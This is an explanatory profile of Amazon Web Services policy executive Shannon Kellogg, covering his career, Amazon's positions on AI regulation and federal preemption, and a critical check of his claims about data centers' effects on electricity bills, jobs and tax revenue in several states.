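# Shannon Kellogg, Amazon's vice president of public policy for the Americas

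## Who is Shannon Kellogg, and how did he reach his post at Amazon?

Shannon Kellogg, an Amazon vice president, leads public policy for Amazon Web Services (AWS) in the Americas. He joined the company in October 2012 after about 13 years in technology policy, much of it on information security. His staff deal with federal, state and local government in the United States and with governments in Canada, Mexico and Central and South America, on subjects that now include artificial intelligence and data centers. *Remarks of Shannon Kellogg* (2026), the printed text of a speech he gave on Capitol Hill, lists his title in July 2026 as Vice President, Amazon Web Services Public Policy – Americas.

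AWS is Amazon's cloud computing business. It rents out computing power, storage and AI services over the internet, so customers can use machines that AWS owns and runs instead of buying their own. Governments matter to AWS because they write the rules it works under and are also large customers.

A corporate public policy office represents a company to lawmakers, regulators and other officials. Lobbying is part of the work, and Kellogg does some of it himself. VPAP's *Shannon Kellogg*, an entry in a public database of Virginia politics, shows that he registered in May 2025 to lobby in the state on all matters affecting Amazon's presence there. Amazon Web Services' *Job Description*, an undated advertisement for a post covering the western states, lists broader duties: setting up meetings between company executives and senior officials, working through trade associations, watching for sales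 opportunities and threats in the state and local market, and keeping policy goals in line with the plans of the team that sells to those governments. The policy team's advertised aim was to get state and local governments to use more cloud computing. Most of Kellogg's career has combined policy and selling.

Much of the public information about Kellogg comes from short profiles that organizations post of their speakers, fellows and board members. The profiles share whole sentences, so he or Amazon probably supplied the text. Trade press, press releases and letters to Congress independently confirm several of the jobs the profiles list.

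### Early career

Kellogg earned a bachelor's degree in journalism and English from Park University in Missouri and a master's in international transactions from George Mason University in Virginia, according to the fullest profile, *Shannon Kellogg*, from George Mason's National Security Institute, where he is a senior fellow. The first job it lists is program officer at the International Republican Institute, a nonprofit that supports political parties and elections abroad. He worked on the Middle East and North Africa and on countries such as Turkey and Mongolia. An older profile, the Canada Strong and Free Network's *Shannon Kellogg*, adds that he held this job under Senator John McCain, who chaired the institute.

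In 1999 he moved into technology, and over the next few years held what the profiles call senior public policy roles at three industry bodies. One was the Information Technology Association of America, which lobbied in Washington for computing companies.

Another, the Global Internet Project, was a group of senior executives from Asia, Europe and North America who wanted to keep the internet growing quickly. James Clark, a former chairman of Netscape, founded it, and John Patrick of IBM was its chairman by May 2000, according to a release the group issued that month. Reporters had to write to an address at the Information Technology Association of America to join the group's press call, so the two bodies evidently shared some staff, and Kellogg may have worked for both at once. At a technology congress in Virginia, Patrick presented a framework that called for action on infrastructure, governance,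 security and privacy. Tech Monitor reported that the group also objected to software companies keeping their interfaces closed and to unreasonable charges for connecting to local phone networks.

The third employer, the Business Software Alliance, represented software makers before governments. It worked mainly on copyright, but by 2002 it was also running surveys and publishing guidance on cyber security. In a paper on the subject, the Business Software Alliance (2003) cited a rise in reported security incidents from nearly 22,000 in all of 2000 to 76,000 in the first half of 2003, and asked why progress was so slow when proven technology was readily available.

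The profiles give no titles, dates or particular policies for Kellogg's years at the three bodies, so his role there is unclear. His public statements are easier to trace from 2006, by which time he was at RSA Security.

### RSA and EMC

RSA made products for proving identity online, including login tokens and digital certificates. According to the profiles, Kellogg spent nine years at RSA and its later parent EMC, a data storage company that is now part of Dell, so he would have joined RSA in about 2003.

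Lynn McNulty had held the government affairs job at RSA from 1997 to 2000 and was heavily involved in the long dispute over export controls, the government's limits on selling commercial encryption abroad. ISPAB's *Lynn McNulty, CISSP*, a biography from a federal advisory board on information security, also mentions electronic signatures, health privacy and the money Congress gave agencies for security. By the mid-2000s, RSA's outside lobbyists were also working on a financial data bill and a personal data privacy bill, according to ProPublica's *Lobbying by RSA Security*, which does not list Kellogg among the lobbyists.

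In a July 2006 press release from RSA Security, Kellogg, then the company's director of government and industry affairs, promised "leading technology expertise and customer service" to federal agencies trying to comply with a new standard for access to buildings and computer systems. A presidential directive required federal employees and contractors to start using the standard by that October, and RSA sold software for issuing and managing the identity cards involved. The release is ordinary marketing copy, but it shows that Kellogg's policy job included helping RSA sell to a market that a government rule had created.

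EMC bought RSA later that year, and Kellogg became EMC's director of information security policy. He held that post when FCW, a trade magazine for federal technology managers, interviewed him for *Inside the protection business* (2008), his fullest statement on security from this period. He described a criminal market in hacking tools that other groups, possibly including some with state backing, had begun to use, and he expected online espionage to grow for at least another couple of years. He said that no single product would stop it, and that an organization that only guarded its perimeter, or only controlled access, would lose.

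Kellogg was most critical of the Federal Information Security Management Act (FISMA), which set security duties for federal agencies. He credited it with making senior officials pay attention and requiring staff training. But he said that agencies with good FISMA grades often still had many security incidents. Security professionals at "very substantial" agencies had told him they spent 85 to 90 percent of their budgets on complying with the law. He wanted a lighter certification process so that the people in charge of risk could focus on reducing it.

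The budget figure is second-hand, and he named no agency. EMC also had a financial interest, since agencies could spend money saved on paperwork on security products like the ones it sold. Still, he made a specific complaint about how a rule worked in practice and did not ask for the law's repeal. He was less sure about how to share information on threats, saying that he and many others had not yet worked out how companies and government could best warn each other quickly enough for the warnings to be useful.

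He also did policy work outside the company. In 2008 he sat on a cybersecurity commission at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and on the board of the National Cyber Security Alliance, a nonprofit that teaches the public to use the internet safely. FCW credited him with helping to establish the alliance. The Canada Strong and Free Network profile lists him on the alliance's board from 2004 to 2011, including periods as chairman and treasurer. A board list from the National Cyber Security Alliance (2011) shows that he was still a member that March, alongside executives from Google, Facebook, Visa and Lockheed Martin. By then he was EMC's senior director of government affairs and public policy and, according to the profiles, ran its Washington office.

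In 2012 EMC asked Congress for some of what Kellogg had argued for in 2008. That February, two EMC executives, Coviello and Martin (2012), wrote to four Senate committee leaders to back a cybersecurity bill and set out what it should contain. They asked for a FISMA update that would let agencies monitor their systems continuously, and for legal terms that would let companies and government share threat information with each other. They also wanted a national law on notifying people of data breaches that would preempt, or override, the "patchwork quilt" of state laws. The letter listed Kellogg as the contact for Senate staff. His part in drafting it is unknown, but the first two requests closely match his interview. In July Coviello (2012) wrote again to support a revised version of the bill, which never became law. Kellogg left for Amazon that October.

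### The move to Amazon

The profiles describe Kellogg as the first public policy hire for AWS. Amazon already had policy staff when he joined in 2012, but none who worked only on the cloud business. Paul Misener, for example, was Amazon's vice president for global public policy from February 2000 to May 2016, according to Webit's *Paul Misener*, a conference biography.

That business already had a head of government sales, Teresa Carlson, who was also its lead public policy adviser for the public sector worldwide, according to Federal News Network's *Teresa Carlson* (2013). Combining the two roles made sense for AWS, because a cloud company that wanted government customers had to persuade officials to change how they bought. Government purchasing rules and processes had developed around agencies that bought equipment and kept it in their own buildings. Renting capacity by use raised questions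 about how to budget for it and who was responsible for security.

Speaking as a company representative, Kellogg later recalled that when he started at AWS in Washington, "a lot of people didn't understand what cloud computing even was." But agencies already had instructions to consider the cloud before he arrived, because the Obama administration had issued a plan in 2010 to reform federal information technology and followed it with a "cloud-first" strategy. His previous employer had been making a similar case. EMC (2011) sent the technology chief of its federal division to testify before a House subcommittee about the federal shift to cloud computing, a year before Kellogg changed jobs. By 2012, official policy favored the cloud, and the remaining work was to get individual agencies and legislators to act on it.

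*Driving Innovation through Federal investments* (Carlson, 2014), a submission to the Senate Appropriations Committee, set out AWS's argument at the time that greater use of the cloud would save agencies money while their budgets were tight and let them work faster. Agencies also had to trust a supplier's security before putting their data on its machines, and Kellogg's background was useful here because he had spent nine years talking to officials about security.

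It is hard to judge how much Kellogg contributed to the growth of AWS's government business. The National Security Institute's profile calls him "instrumental" in policy strategies that supported the rapid growth of government business at RSA, EMC and Amazon. *Shannon Kellogg*, a profile from the Western Hemisphere business forum AS/COA, credits him with "a major role" instead. Both profiles say he advised company leaders on large bids for federal, state and foreign government contracts, and helped AWS's public sector business grow to billions of dollars. Neither names a bid, so his work can't be separated from that of the sales staff or from the general spread of cloud computing.

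Lobbying disclosures at least confirm the subject matter of Kellogg's work. *Lobbying Report* (Huseman, 2022), a federal filing for 2021, lists him among the Amazon lobbyists on cloud computing, government procurement and the modernization of federal computer systems. It also lists him under trade policy and under the technology and space parts of the annual defense bill. On procurement, Amazon lobbied offices including the Defense Department and the General Services Administration, which does much of the government's buying.

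### The 2019 interview and the promotion

Kellogg spoke about federal cloud buying at an AWS conference in Washington in June 2019. He said that policymakers increasingly saw the cloud as a way to strengthen cybersecurity, according to SiliconANGLE's *Conversation has changed as AWS works with government customers to modernize IT* (2019). The outlet disclosed that its video arm was a paid media partner for the event and that sponsors had no editorial control.

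The big dispute at the time was over the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure contract, or JEDI, a Defense Department cloud contract worth $10 billion. Oracle, a rival supplier, had sued, claiming that the process favored AWS because of its earlier ties to department officials. Kellogg responded by calling Oracle one of the "legacy players" that protect their business model and profit margins and do not listen to customers. He may have been right about Oracle's motives, but nothing SiliconANGLE quoted from him addressed the claim about the ties. The department gave the contract to Microsoft that October and canceled it in 2021.

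He was happier talking about the OPEN Government Data Act, which became law in January 2019 and requires agencies to publish nonsensitive data. He counted it among the important things "we've gotten done" and said it had taken a lot of outreach to policymakers. AWS already ran a registry of open data on its own cloud, so the law suited the company as well as serving the public. The interview contains no details about what AWS did to help the bill pass.

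Kellogg became a vice president at some point between October 2012 and June 2019, probably by 2018. SiliconANGLE introduced him as vice president of public policy for the Americas, so he had that title by June 2019. The Canada Strong and Free Network profile calls him a vice president and a 19-year veteran of the industry, which would date the profile to about 2018 if his career is counted from 1999. An undated AWS advertisement for a western states post has the new hire reporting to a "Director of AWS Public Policy - Americas," which suggests that the head of the team once ranked as a director, but it does not name the director. Federal lobbying forms do not show when he was promoted, because they have no space for a lobbyist's current job title.

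## Which issues does the job cover, and what have he and Amazon said about AI rules?

Kellogg's job covers one Amazon business in the Americas. Other vice presidents of public policy handle other parts of the company. For example, Brian Huseman responded for Amazon when members of the House of Representatives proposed bills that could have hurt the merchants who sell through Amazon's online store.

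David Zapolsky is responsible for public policy across Amazon. In 2024 he was senior vice president of global public policy and general counsel. Amazon now gives his title as Chief Global Affairs and Legal Officer, on a page that lists speaking events as recent as February 2026. His job covers legal affairs, public policy, government relations and compliance in the United States and abroad, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *David Zapolsky*. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Chief Legal Officer Pay Dips Without Biannual Stock Award* (2026) shows that he still led both the global affairs and legal departments in April 2026. An older profile of Kellogg places him on the leadership team of Amazon's Global Corporate Affairs group. Kellogg's current profile doesn't mention this, and neither profile names his manager.

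AWS specialists also speak on AI, including in Kellogg's region. In February 2024 Nicole Foster, the AWS director for global artificial intelligence and Canada public policy, testified to a parliamentary committee studying Canada's proposed AI law. She told members that AWS had "aligned to the White House commitments" and wanted to see them adopted internationally (openparliament.ca, 2024). Seven AI companies, including Amazon, had made these voluntary commitments to the Biden administration in 2023. They agreed, among other things, to test AI systems for safety before release and to develop watermarks for AI-generated content, according to TechTarget's *Amazon weighs in on AI regulation*.

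### How the list of issues has changed

The profiles of Kellogg are undated, but four of them list his years of experience in technology, which gives them rough dates. The oldest is from the Canada Strong and Free Network. The next is from the Meridian International Center, a diplomacy nonprofit in Washington, and the two latest are from the National Security Institute.

| Profile | Years in technology | Approximate date | Issues, in the order listed |
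|---|---|---|---|
| Canada Strong and Free Network | 19 | 2018 | Cloud computing, cybersecurity, procurement, renewable energy |
| Meridian International Center | 22 | 2021 | Cloud computing, cybersecurity, data protection, procurement, trade and export controls, tax, machine learning, six others |
| National Security Institute, older version | 23 | 2022 | Procurement, IT modernization, cybersecurity, data protection, trade and export controls, tax, AI, several others |
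| National Security Institute, current version | 26 | 2025 | AI, energy and sustainability, procurement, IT modernization, cybersecurity, data protection, trade and export controls, economic policy, data centers, workforce |

The order is fairly certain, though each date could be off by a year. Other wording in the last two versions also fits this order. Kellogg joined in 2012, and one version describes growth at AWS "over the past decade" while the other describes it "over the past 12 years."

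AI was not on the list of issues in about 2018. It later appeared seventh, first as machine learning and then as artificial intelligence, and by about 2025 it was at the top. Cloud computing topped the two oldest lists but is no longer listed as a separate issue. Data centers appear only in the newest list.

The order of the list is weak evidence of how Kellogg spends his time. AI may have moved to the top because audiences wanted to hear about it. His page for the January 2026 CES, the consumer technology trade show, lists a session on power grids and data centers.

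### Data protection, export controls and trade

Three of the subjects on the list are broad enough to need an example.

One data protection question is who controls the information that customers put into AI models running on AWS's machines. A hospital that wants a model to summarize patient records, for example, needs to know whether the provider can keep the records or train on them. In a 2024 policy post, Amazon said it had built protections into Bedrock, the AWS service that offers a choice of AI models, so that customers could control how their data was used. Amazon presented this as a product feature and did not ask for any particular privacy law.

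Export controls now affect AWS mainly through advanced chips. AWS has data centers in many countries, so limits on exporting American chips may also limit what it can install. When the Trump administration asked for advice on its AI Action Plan in 2025, Amazon's requests included access to cloud services and chips, according to PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want*. The summary does not include which rules Amazon wanted changed. Anthropic, an AI developer in which Amazon has invested, asked for tighter controls, including on the Nvidia H20, a chip that was exempt at the time.

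On trade, Amazon urged the White House in the same submission to promote international standards so that AI rules in different countries would work together. A newer trade question is how to run the American AI Exports Program, a federal effort to sell complete packages of American AI technology abroad. A cloud provider could supply a large part of such a package. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI Exports Program Comments* (2025) responded to the government's questions about the program on behalf of business in general, so it does not establish Amazon's view.

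None of these statements is attributed to Kellogg or any other individual at Amazon. The profiles make clear that his team is responsible for these subjects, but not what he thinks about them.

### Board seats and fellowship

According to his current profile, Kellogg sits on the boards of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that studies technology policy; the American Council on Renewable Energy, a nonprofit that promotes renewable power; and the Data Center Coalition, a trade association for companies that own or use data centers. All three groups work on subjects that his team also handles for Amazon.

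ITIF's own site lists him as a board member, and he has held the seat since about 2018 or earlier. The profile is the only source for his other two seats, at the Data Center Coalition and the renewable energy council. He was secretary of both in about 2021. The profile now lists him as vice chairman of the coalition, and its later versions list him only as a board member of the council.

His fellowship at George Mason University's National Security Institute appears to be current. In the summer of 2026, the institute was still identifying him as a fellow when it listed his media appearances and speeches. The profiles from about 2021 and 2022 call him a visiting fellow, and the newest a senior fellow.

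### Kellogg on responsible AI

Kellogg gave his fullest published answer on how to use AI responsibly in an interview with the Virginia Economic Development Partnership (VEDP), the state agency that recruits businesses to Virginia. VEDP released the interview as a podcast on October 15, 2024 (VEDP, *Data Center Solutions at Scale*, 2024), and also published an edited text. Meghan Welch, a VEDP vice president, asked him what practices companies should follow.

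He began with education, mentioning an AWS scholarship program and Amazon courses on bias and fairness. Then he went through the life of an AI system in three stages, as VEDP printed his answer:

- In design, a company should define the use case, meaning the particular job the system is for. It should also set criteria for performance and consider how the system could affect users and other people.
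- While building the system, the company should train and adjust it repeatedly, evaluate it carefully and look for ways to reduce the risks it finds.
- Once the system is in use, the company should keep checking its performance, collect feedback and consider human oversight.

He called human oversight and control "very important" and said the same, more emphatically, of a risk-based approach.

This is sensible advice, and the first step matters a lot. A company that has not decided what a system is for cannot say what counts as a failure, so it cannot test the system properly. But the answer is about what companies should do voluntarily. Kellogg did not say which of these steps the law should require, who outside the company should check them, or what should happen when a system fails, and Welch did not ask. The interview was friendly, and Welch had earlier thanked Kellogg for Amazon's commitment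 to Virginia.

In the interview, Kellogg used "risk-based" to describe how a developer should deal with risks in its own system. Amazon's statements on regulation use the term more broadly, for laws that are strict about harmful or high-stakes uses of AI and lighter on the rest. The two ideas are compatible, but the interview is not evidence of what Kellogg thinks an AI law should contain.

Kellogg also attended a Washington AI Network event on July 11, 2024, for the first anniversary of the White House commitments. The network published photographs of him with Zapolsky and the panelists, and with the chief of staff of the Commerce Department bureau that administers export controls. Its account does not list him among the speakers. Zapolsky spoke for Amazon in a conversation with the network's founder, Tammy Haddad, which was followed by a panel with Representative Don Beyer, a State Department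 official and the head of the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit.

### Amazon's position in 2024

Amazon set out the AI rules it wanted in the same 2024 post that described Bedrock's data protections. It wanted the federal government to take the lead because legislators across the country had introduced hundreds of AI bills that year, which could create a patchwork of state regulations. It also wanted regulation by sector and risk rather than a "one-size-fits-all approach", with most attention to uses that could affect people's health, safety or civil rights. It said Japan, the United Kingdom and Australia were doing something similar.

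In the post, Amazon said it was committed to developing AI responsibly and that "regulation should require others to do the same."

Zapolsky had explained the reasoning at a technology policy conference that February. According to TechTarget, he said policymakers should start with a use that worried them and work backward to the rule that would prevent the harm. He accepted that AI used for decisions about health, safety or civil rights needed great care. But he thought it "particularly fraught" to regulate something that people did not yet understand and that did not really exist, since a rule might block uses that could save lives.

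There is a good argument for regulating how AI is used. The same model can write advertising copy or screen job applicants, and only the second is likely to violate someone's civil rights. The approach also suits AWS, which builds models and rents out the machines that run them. Rules on uses tend to put the main burden on the bank, hospital or employer that uses a model, and less on companies like AWS.

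The weakness is that some dangers don't belong to any one sector. If a model is good at breaking into computer systems, the risk depends on its abilities and who can get access to it, and a hospital or bank regulator is badly placed to deal with that. Zapolsky's advice to wait for an identifiable use also works less well when capabilities improve quickly, because the harm may happen before regulators can write a rule.

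### Criticism of the voluntary approach

For the anniversary of the White House commitments, Amazon published a post saying it had made significant progress in deploying AI responsibly, being transparent and sharing information with governments. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that wanted binding safety laws, responded to a post by Zapolsky from the same period, which was apparently this one.

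In *Assessing Amazon's Call for 'Global Responsible AI Policies'* (2024), the Center for AI Policy welcomed some of Amazon's measures, such as watermarking images and publishing model cards (documents that describe a model). But it objected that shareholders usually reward executives for profits, not for keeping informal promises. It wanted Congress to set minimum safety standards with financial penalties. Amazon could help design the standards, but outside evaluators would decide whether the company had met them, and the government could order changes if it had not.

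The group did not show that Amazon had broken any of its commitments, and its argument about incentives would apply to any large developer. Still, the argument is relevant because neither Amazon, in its post, nor Kellogg, in his later interview, explained how anyone outside the company would find out if it fell short. Amazon does not appear to have replied.

Some investors have raised a similar problem. IPJC (2026), a faith-based justice center in Seattle, argued that shareholders can't tell whether Amazon is keeping its commitments because the company discloses too little about how its AI is used. Part of the complaint concerns Ring, Amazon's doorbell camera business, which is outside Kellogg's job because it is not part of AWS.

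Amazon's security chief, Steve Schmidt, sounded less open to regulation than the 2024 post did. In June 2025 he said that regulation of any kind "tends to retard progress" and that Amazon preferred to let industry work out the right standards, with customers driving the process. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Security Chief Urges Hands-Off Approach to AI Regulation* (2025) grouped him with officials at other large technology companies who wanted fewer rules.

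Schmidt runs security for Amazon and AWS and does not set the company's public policy, and he may have been thinking mainly of technical standards. But his remark is hard to reconcile with a request for regulation that makes other companies behave responsibly. The politics had also changed by then. President Trump had repealed the Biden administration's AI order on his first day back in office, as PYMNTS's *Amazon Executive Says Government Regulation of AI Could Limit Progress* noted, and Congress was considering a 10-year freeze on state AI regulation.

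### Federal preemption

When Congress preempts state laws, it normally replaces them with a national rule, but the proposed freeze did not include one. Only part of Amazon's role in the proposal is publicly known.

In its submission on the AI Action Plan earlier in 2025, Amazon expressed concern about a "growing patchwork of approaches to AI regulation" but did not explicitly ask for preemption, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. OpenAI, Google and Meta all did. TechNet, a trade group that includes Amazon, in effect asked for it too by suggesting a moratorium on state laws about the most advanced models until national standards existed.

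In June the Financial Times reported that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were lobbying for the 10-year ban through Incompas, another trade body. None of the four would comment, according to AppleInsider's *Meta, Amazon and more want 10 year ban on states regulating AI*. Incompas's chief executive, Chip Pickering, defended the ban, saying conflicting state rules would hurt American companies in the race against China. If the report was right, Incompas was asking for more than Amazon had asked for under its own name.

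Obsolete disputed the claim that state laws conflict. Its author asked supporters of the ban for two AI laws that could not both be obeyed, and was given the example of states defining AI in 57 different ways. Differing definitions cost companies money, but a company can usually satisfy all the laws by complying with the strictest one. California state senator Scott Wiener also objected that companies tell states to leave an issue to Congress and then make it impossible for Congress to act. EMC's 2012 letter to the Senate, which listed Kellogg as its contact, made the same complaint about state data breach laws that the ban's supporters made about AI laws.

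The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1, 2025 to remove the freeze from the tax bill (Bloomberg Law, *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill*, 2025). When the White House published its AI Action Plan later that month, Amazon said it was working "at the state and federal level to establish consistent standards." This statement was milder than its 2024 position and could mean either a single national law or similar laws in every state.

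Congress returned to the question in 2026, this time with proposals that included national rules. Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) describes a House bill, introduced in July, that would require the largest developers to undergo independent audits and report serious incidents. It would also replace state rules on catastrophic risk with a uniform national standard. The sponsors call the bill "risk-based," but it regulates the developers of powerful models, whereas Amazon's 2024 post concentrated on how AI is used. In September, Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported on a Senate draft that would also override state AI laws. The draft would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the federal government block the release of unsafe models.

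TechNet had welcomed an earlier draft of the House proposal in June as a step toward clear national rules instead of a patchwork of state ones. A trade group's statement doesn't commit its individual members, and Amazon does not appear to have taken a public position on either proposal by early December 2026.

In September, after executives at OpenAI and Anthropic had called for a slower pace of development, Amazon responded that it did not see a choice between progress and safety. It said that developers should release models only when they were ready and safe, but it did not back a slowdown, according to Reuters' *Amazon Enters AI Safety Fray, Calls For "Rigorous Testing," Safeguards* (2026). Tom Parnell, the spokesperson who gave Amazon's response, also said he expected the industry to work with government on suitable protections, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *亚马逊：AI模型必须经过严格测试，确认足够安全才能发布*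 (2026), citing Bloomberg. Amazon invests in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and AWS sells computing power to AI developers, so a slowdown could cost it business.

According to *Get the foundation right* (Moore, 2026), AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, said in November that AI safety could not rely on an "emergency brake" and urged companies to be bold in using AI. Parnell's call for rigorous testing before release leaves open who would do the testing and whether the government could stop a release. The House and Senate proposals would settle both points by law.

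## What is his case for data centers, and how well does it hold up?

Kellogg has said much more in public about data centers than about AI rules. He made his fullest case for data centers on July 24, 2026, at a Capitol Hill conference run by the Lexington Institute, a think tank. Opponents were calling for temporary bans on approving or building new ones, and he wanted to talk Congress out of the idea.

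Kellogg began by arguing that the United States needs data centers to lead in AI, and more electricity to run them. "Energy leadership equals AI leadership," he said. He said Amazon was spending $200 billion on infrastructure worldwide in 2026, most of it for AI. Six days later the company raised that to $220 billion, according to RBN Energy (2026), and its chief executive, Andrew Jassy, said even this would not meet demand.

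Kellogg said Amazon pays the full cost of its electricity and is committed to keeping its data centers from raising consumers' bills. He said the company spent $1.8 billion in 2025 on grid equipment, network upgrades and water utility improvements, but he did not break down the total. He also said communities gain jobs and tax revenue. His main example was Richmond County, North Carolina, a rural area that lost its textile industry decades ago, where Amazon is investing $10 billion and promises 500 jobs.

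He accepted that people who want moratoriums have real concerns about affordability and growth. But he argued that a moratorium doesn't lower anyone's electric bill or strengthen the grid, and only delays the investment that would. He asked Congress to speed up permitting instead.

The case against moratoriums depends heavily on the claim about costs. A ban costs neighbors money if a data center would have lowered their bills, but it protects them while it lasts if their bills would have gone up.

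### Electricity bills in Indiana

A utility spreads the cost of its power plants and lines across its ratepayers, the households and businesses that pay its regulated prices. Depending on its contract, a very large new customer can reduce everyone else's share by paying more than it costs to serve, or increase it by leaving early or requiring new plants that its payments don't cover.

Kellogg's best example is northern Indiana, where he said a deal with the utility NIPSCO would return $1 billion to customers over 15 years. Amazon will take up to 2,400 megawatts by the end of 2032. NIPSCO expects its load without data centers to be about 2,300 megawatts in 2028, according to Utility Dive, so Amazon could use as much power as everyone else combined. A sister company of NIPSCO will build and own the new power plants, so its investors bear the risk. Amazon will pay for that capacity and for its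 energy, plus a charge for using the existing system. NIPSCO will credit the money from that last charge to its other customers' bills.

The Indiana Utility Regulatory Commission approved this deal in June 2026. In its *Order of the Commission* (2026), the commission found that Amazon would cover the extra cost of serving it and contribute about $1.1 billion toward the existing system, which supports Kellogg's figure. By then NiSource, NIPSCO's parent company, estimated that existing customers would save about $1.4 billion.

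But the commission's test was less strict than the phrase "full costs" implies. Amazon had to cover the costs it added and make "some" contribution to the rest. The Citizens Action Coalition, a consumer group, wanted Amazon to pay the transmission rate that NIPSCO already charges a class of existing customers, which the group said would produce $3 billion to $3.5 billion in credits. NIPSCO answered that this ignored about $7 billion of new investment that other customers would not have to pay for under the deal. The commission sided with NIPSCO because there was no evidence that Amazon would have paid more, or come at all, on the group's terms.

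The credit is also small next to recent increases. When NIPSCO announced the deal, it estimated the credit at about $7 a month for a household. The coalition's witness testified that a customer using 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month had seen a 49 percent increase over two years.

Kellogg also cited the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a White House pledge that Amazon and other large data center companies signed earlier in 2026. Amazon says it agrees that data centers should pay the full cost of their energy infrastructure. In the Indiana case, the coalition argued that the NIPSCO deal fell short of the pledge because the utility could still ask to charge other customers for part of a transmission upgrade. NIPSCO replied that it would first have to prove to the commission that those customers benefited. Otherwise, Amazon or the sister company would pay, it said.

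His other Indiana example is less certain. He said Indiana Michigan Power, which the printed speech calls "Indiana and Michigan Tower," had filed to cut rates for the first time in its history and had credited data centers. The utility's March press release, *I&M Announces Base Rate Reduction for Hoosiers Through Customer Benefits Plan* (2026), did credit revenue from data centers and other large customers, and promised a filing that summer. The utility gave the size of the cut on August 26, a month after the speech. The plan would save a typical household about $100 a year, but the utility does not expect regulators to decide until June 2027. Regulators had already approved a separate cut of about $6 a month from June 2026, as WIBC's *Indiana Michigan Power Announces Lower Bills for Customers* reported.

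Amazon did at least accept formal protections for ratepayers in Indiana. In 2024 it joined Google, Microsoft and consumer advocates in a settlement with a utility there that covers all very large customers, according to Indiana Capital Chronicle's *Ratepayer advocates hail ‘landmark’ settlement with data centers, utility company* (2024).

### The Mississippi savings

Kellogg's largest savings figure is $2 billion over two decades for customers of Entergy Mississippi. Entergy has about 459,000 customers in the state, so the average works out like this:

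$2,000,000,000 ÷ 459,000 customers ÷ 20 years ≈ $218 per customer per year, or about $18 a month.

The average includes factories and shops, so a typical household would probably save less. The saving is relative to what bills would otherwise have been, so bills could still rise. Amazon's projects also account for only part of the $2 billion, which Entergy (2026) attributed to them "among others."

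Most of the money does not come directly from Amazon's payments. Entergy expects to save $1.3 billion by building new power plants sooner, before construction costs rise further, and $700 million on fuel because the new plants are more efficient. Both estimates assume that Entergy would have needed similar plants without Amazon. Entergy says it would have, because it has retired about two-thirds of its generating capacity over the past 15 to 20 years. Ari Peskoe, who directs Harvard's Electricity Law Initiative, questioned whether it would have needed plants of the same size or type. Rozier (2026) reported in *How will Amazon's data centers impact Mississippians' electric bills?* that Entergy declined to provide a comparison of its costs with and without the data centers.

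The contract between Amazon and Entergy is secret. Under a law that Mississippi passed in January 2024 to attract Amazon, the state's Public Service Commission did not have to approve the contract and cannot change its terms. Entergy can charge customers for new plants while building them, and the usual 4 percent cap on annual rate increases does not apply to this spending. The commission can still refuse to let Entergy recover particular costs afterward. Peskoe knew of no other state law that exempted a specific contract from review. Jeremy Vanderloo, an Entergy vice president, acknowledged the difficulty for the public, saying "you are trying to just take our word for it."

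Glaser Schoff, Havumaki and Whited (2026) estimated in *In the Dark* that customers had already paid about $38 million for data center investments by March 2026 and would have paid $74 million by the end of the year. They stressed how uncertain these numbers were, and two environmental groups commissioned the study. Even if the estimates are right, customers could still save money overall, because the plants they are paying for have not yet begun to save fuel. Entergy says data center revenue was a primary reason it avoided a $4.87 monthly increase in July 2026. Nobody outside the deal can calculate the net effect without seeing the contract.

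Kellogg had promoted the Mississippi project from early on. In an August 2024 interview with the Magnolia Tribune, he praised the state's leaders for creating a "very business-friendly environment" through deliberate policy, though he did not mention the new law. He talked mostly about renewable energy. He said Amazon and Entergy had agreed on 650 megawatts of new renewable projects over three years, which would bring Amazon's total in the state to 1.3 gigawatts.

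In 2026 Amazon counted 616 megawatts from five projects, less than half of that total, with about one of the three years left. Entergy is building three gas plants totaling 2,262 megawatts, along with 270 megawatts of solar, according to Glaser Schoff and colleagues. In his 2026 speech, Kellogg promised investment in "new energy sources" but did not mention renewable power.

### Jobs and tax breaks

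One of the job figures in the speech is wrong. Kellogg said a $3 billion campus in Warren County, Mississippi, would create "another 2,000 jobs." Amazon had announced at least 200 jobs at the campus, plus more than 300 that it would support elsewhere in the county. *Amazon continues Mississippi expansion* (2026), from the Mississippi Governor's Office, gives 2,000 as the total for all of Amazon's planned $25 billion investment in the state. Kellogg's error was probably a slip, but his figure was ten times the minimum Amazon had promised at the campus.

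Data centers create few permanent jobs for their cost. In Montgomery County, Missouri, Amazon plans to spend $10 billion and create just over 400 permanent jobs, which is about $25 million per job. The North Carolina project comes to $20 million per job. Construction temporarily employs thousands more people.

Kellogg helped announce the Missouri project on June 15, 2026, and the National Security Institute lists three local television outlets that quoted him that day. Missouri Partnership's *Amazon Selects Missouri for $10 Billion Data Center Campus* (2026) says Amazon promised the county more than $7 million in community contributions, including $3 million for emergency dispatch and over $1 million for a gathering space at the fairgrounds. Kellogg cited the fairgrounds in his speech as evidence that Amazon listens.

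He did not mention the tax break, which is far larger. Amazon would save between $244 million and $982 million in local taxes over 25 years, according to lawsuit documents reported in Gray's *Billion-dollar tax break for Amazon?* At the top of that range, the county would give up almost $2.5 million for each of the 400 jobs, though Amazon has to maintain only 150 jobs to keep the tax break.

Even so, Kellogg's claim about tax revenue holds up well here. Amazon would pay at least $402 million over the 25 years, the sum of the low estimates for its property taxes and its payments in place of taxes. That averages $16 million a year in a county with an annual budget of about $11 million, so it is easy to see why the county commissioners agreed. The land used to bring in less than $9,000 a year, according to Amazon.

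They may still have given away more than they needed to. Kasia Tarczynska of Good Jobs First, a group that tracks business subsidies, told Gray that struggling communities tend to offer bigger tax breaks. She also said that analyses in Georgia, Virginia and Washington had found that tax breaks for data centers can outweigh the revenue. Mississippi initially committed $44 million in direct funding and a $215 million loan, in addition to tax incentives, to win Amazon's first project there.

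### Water

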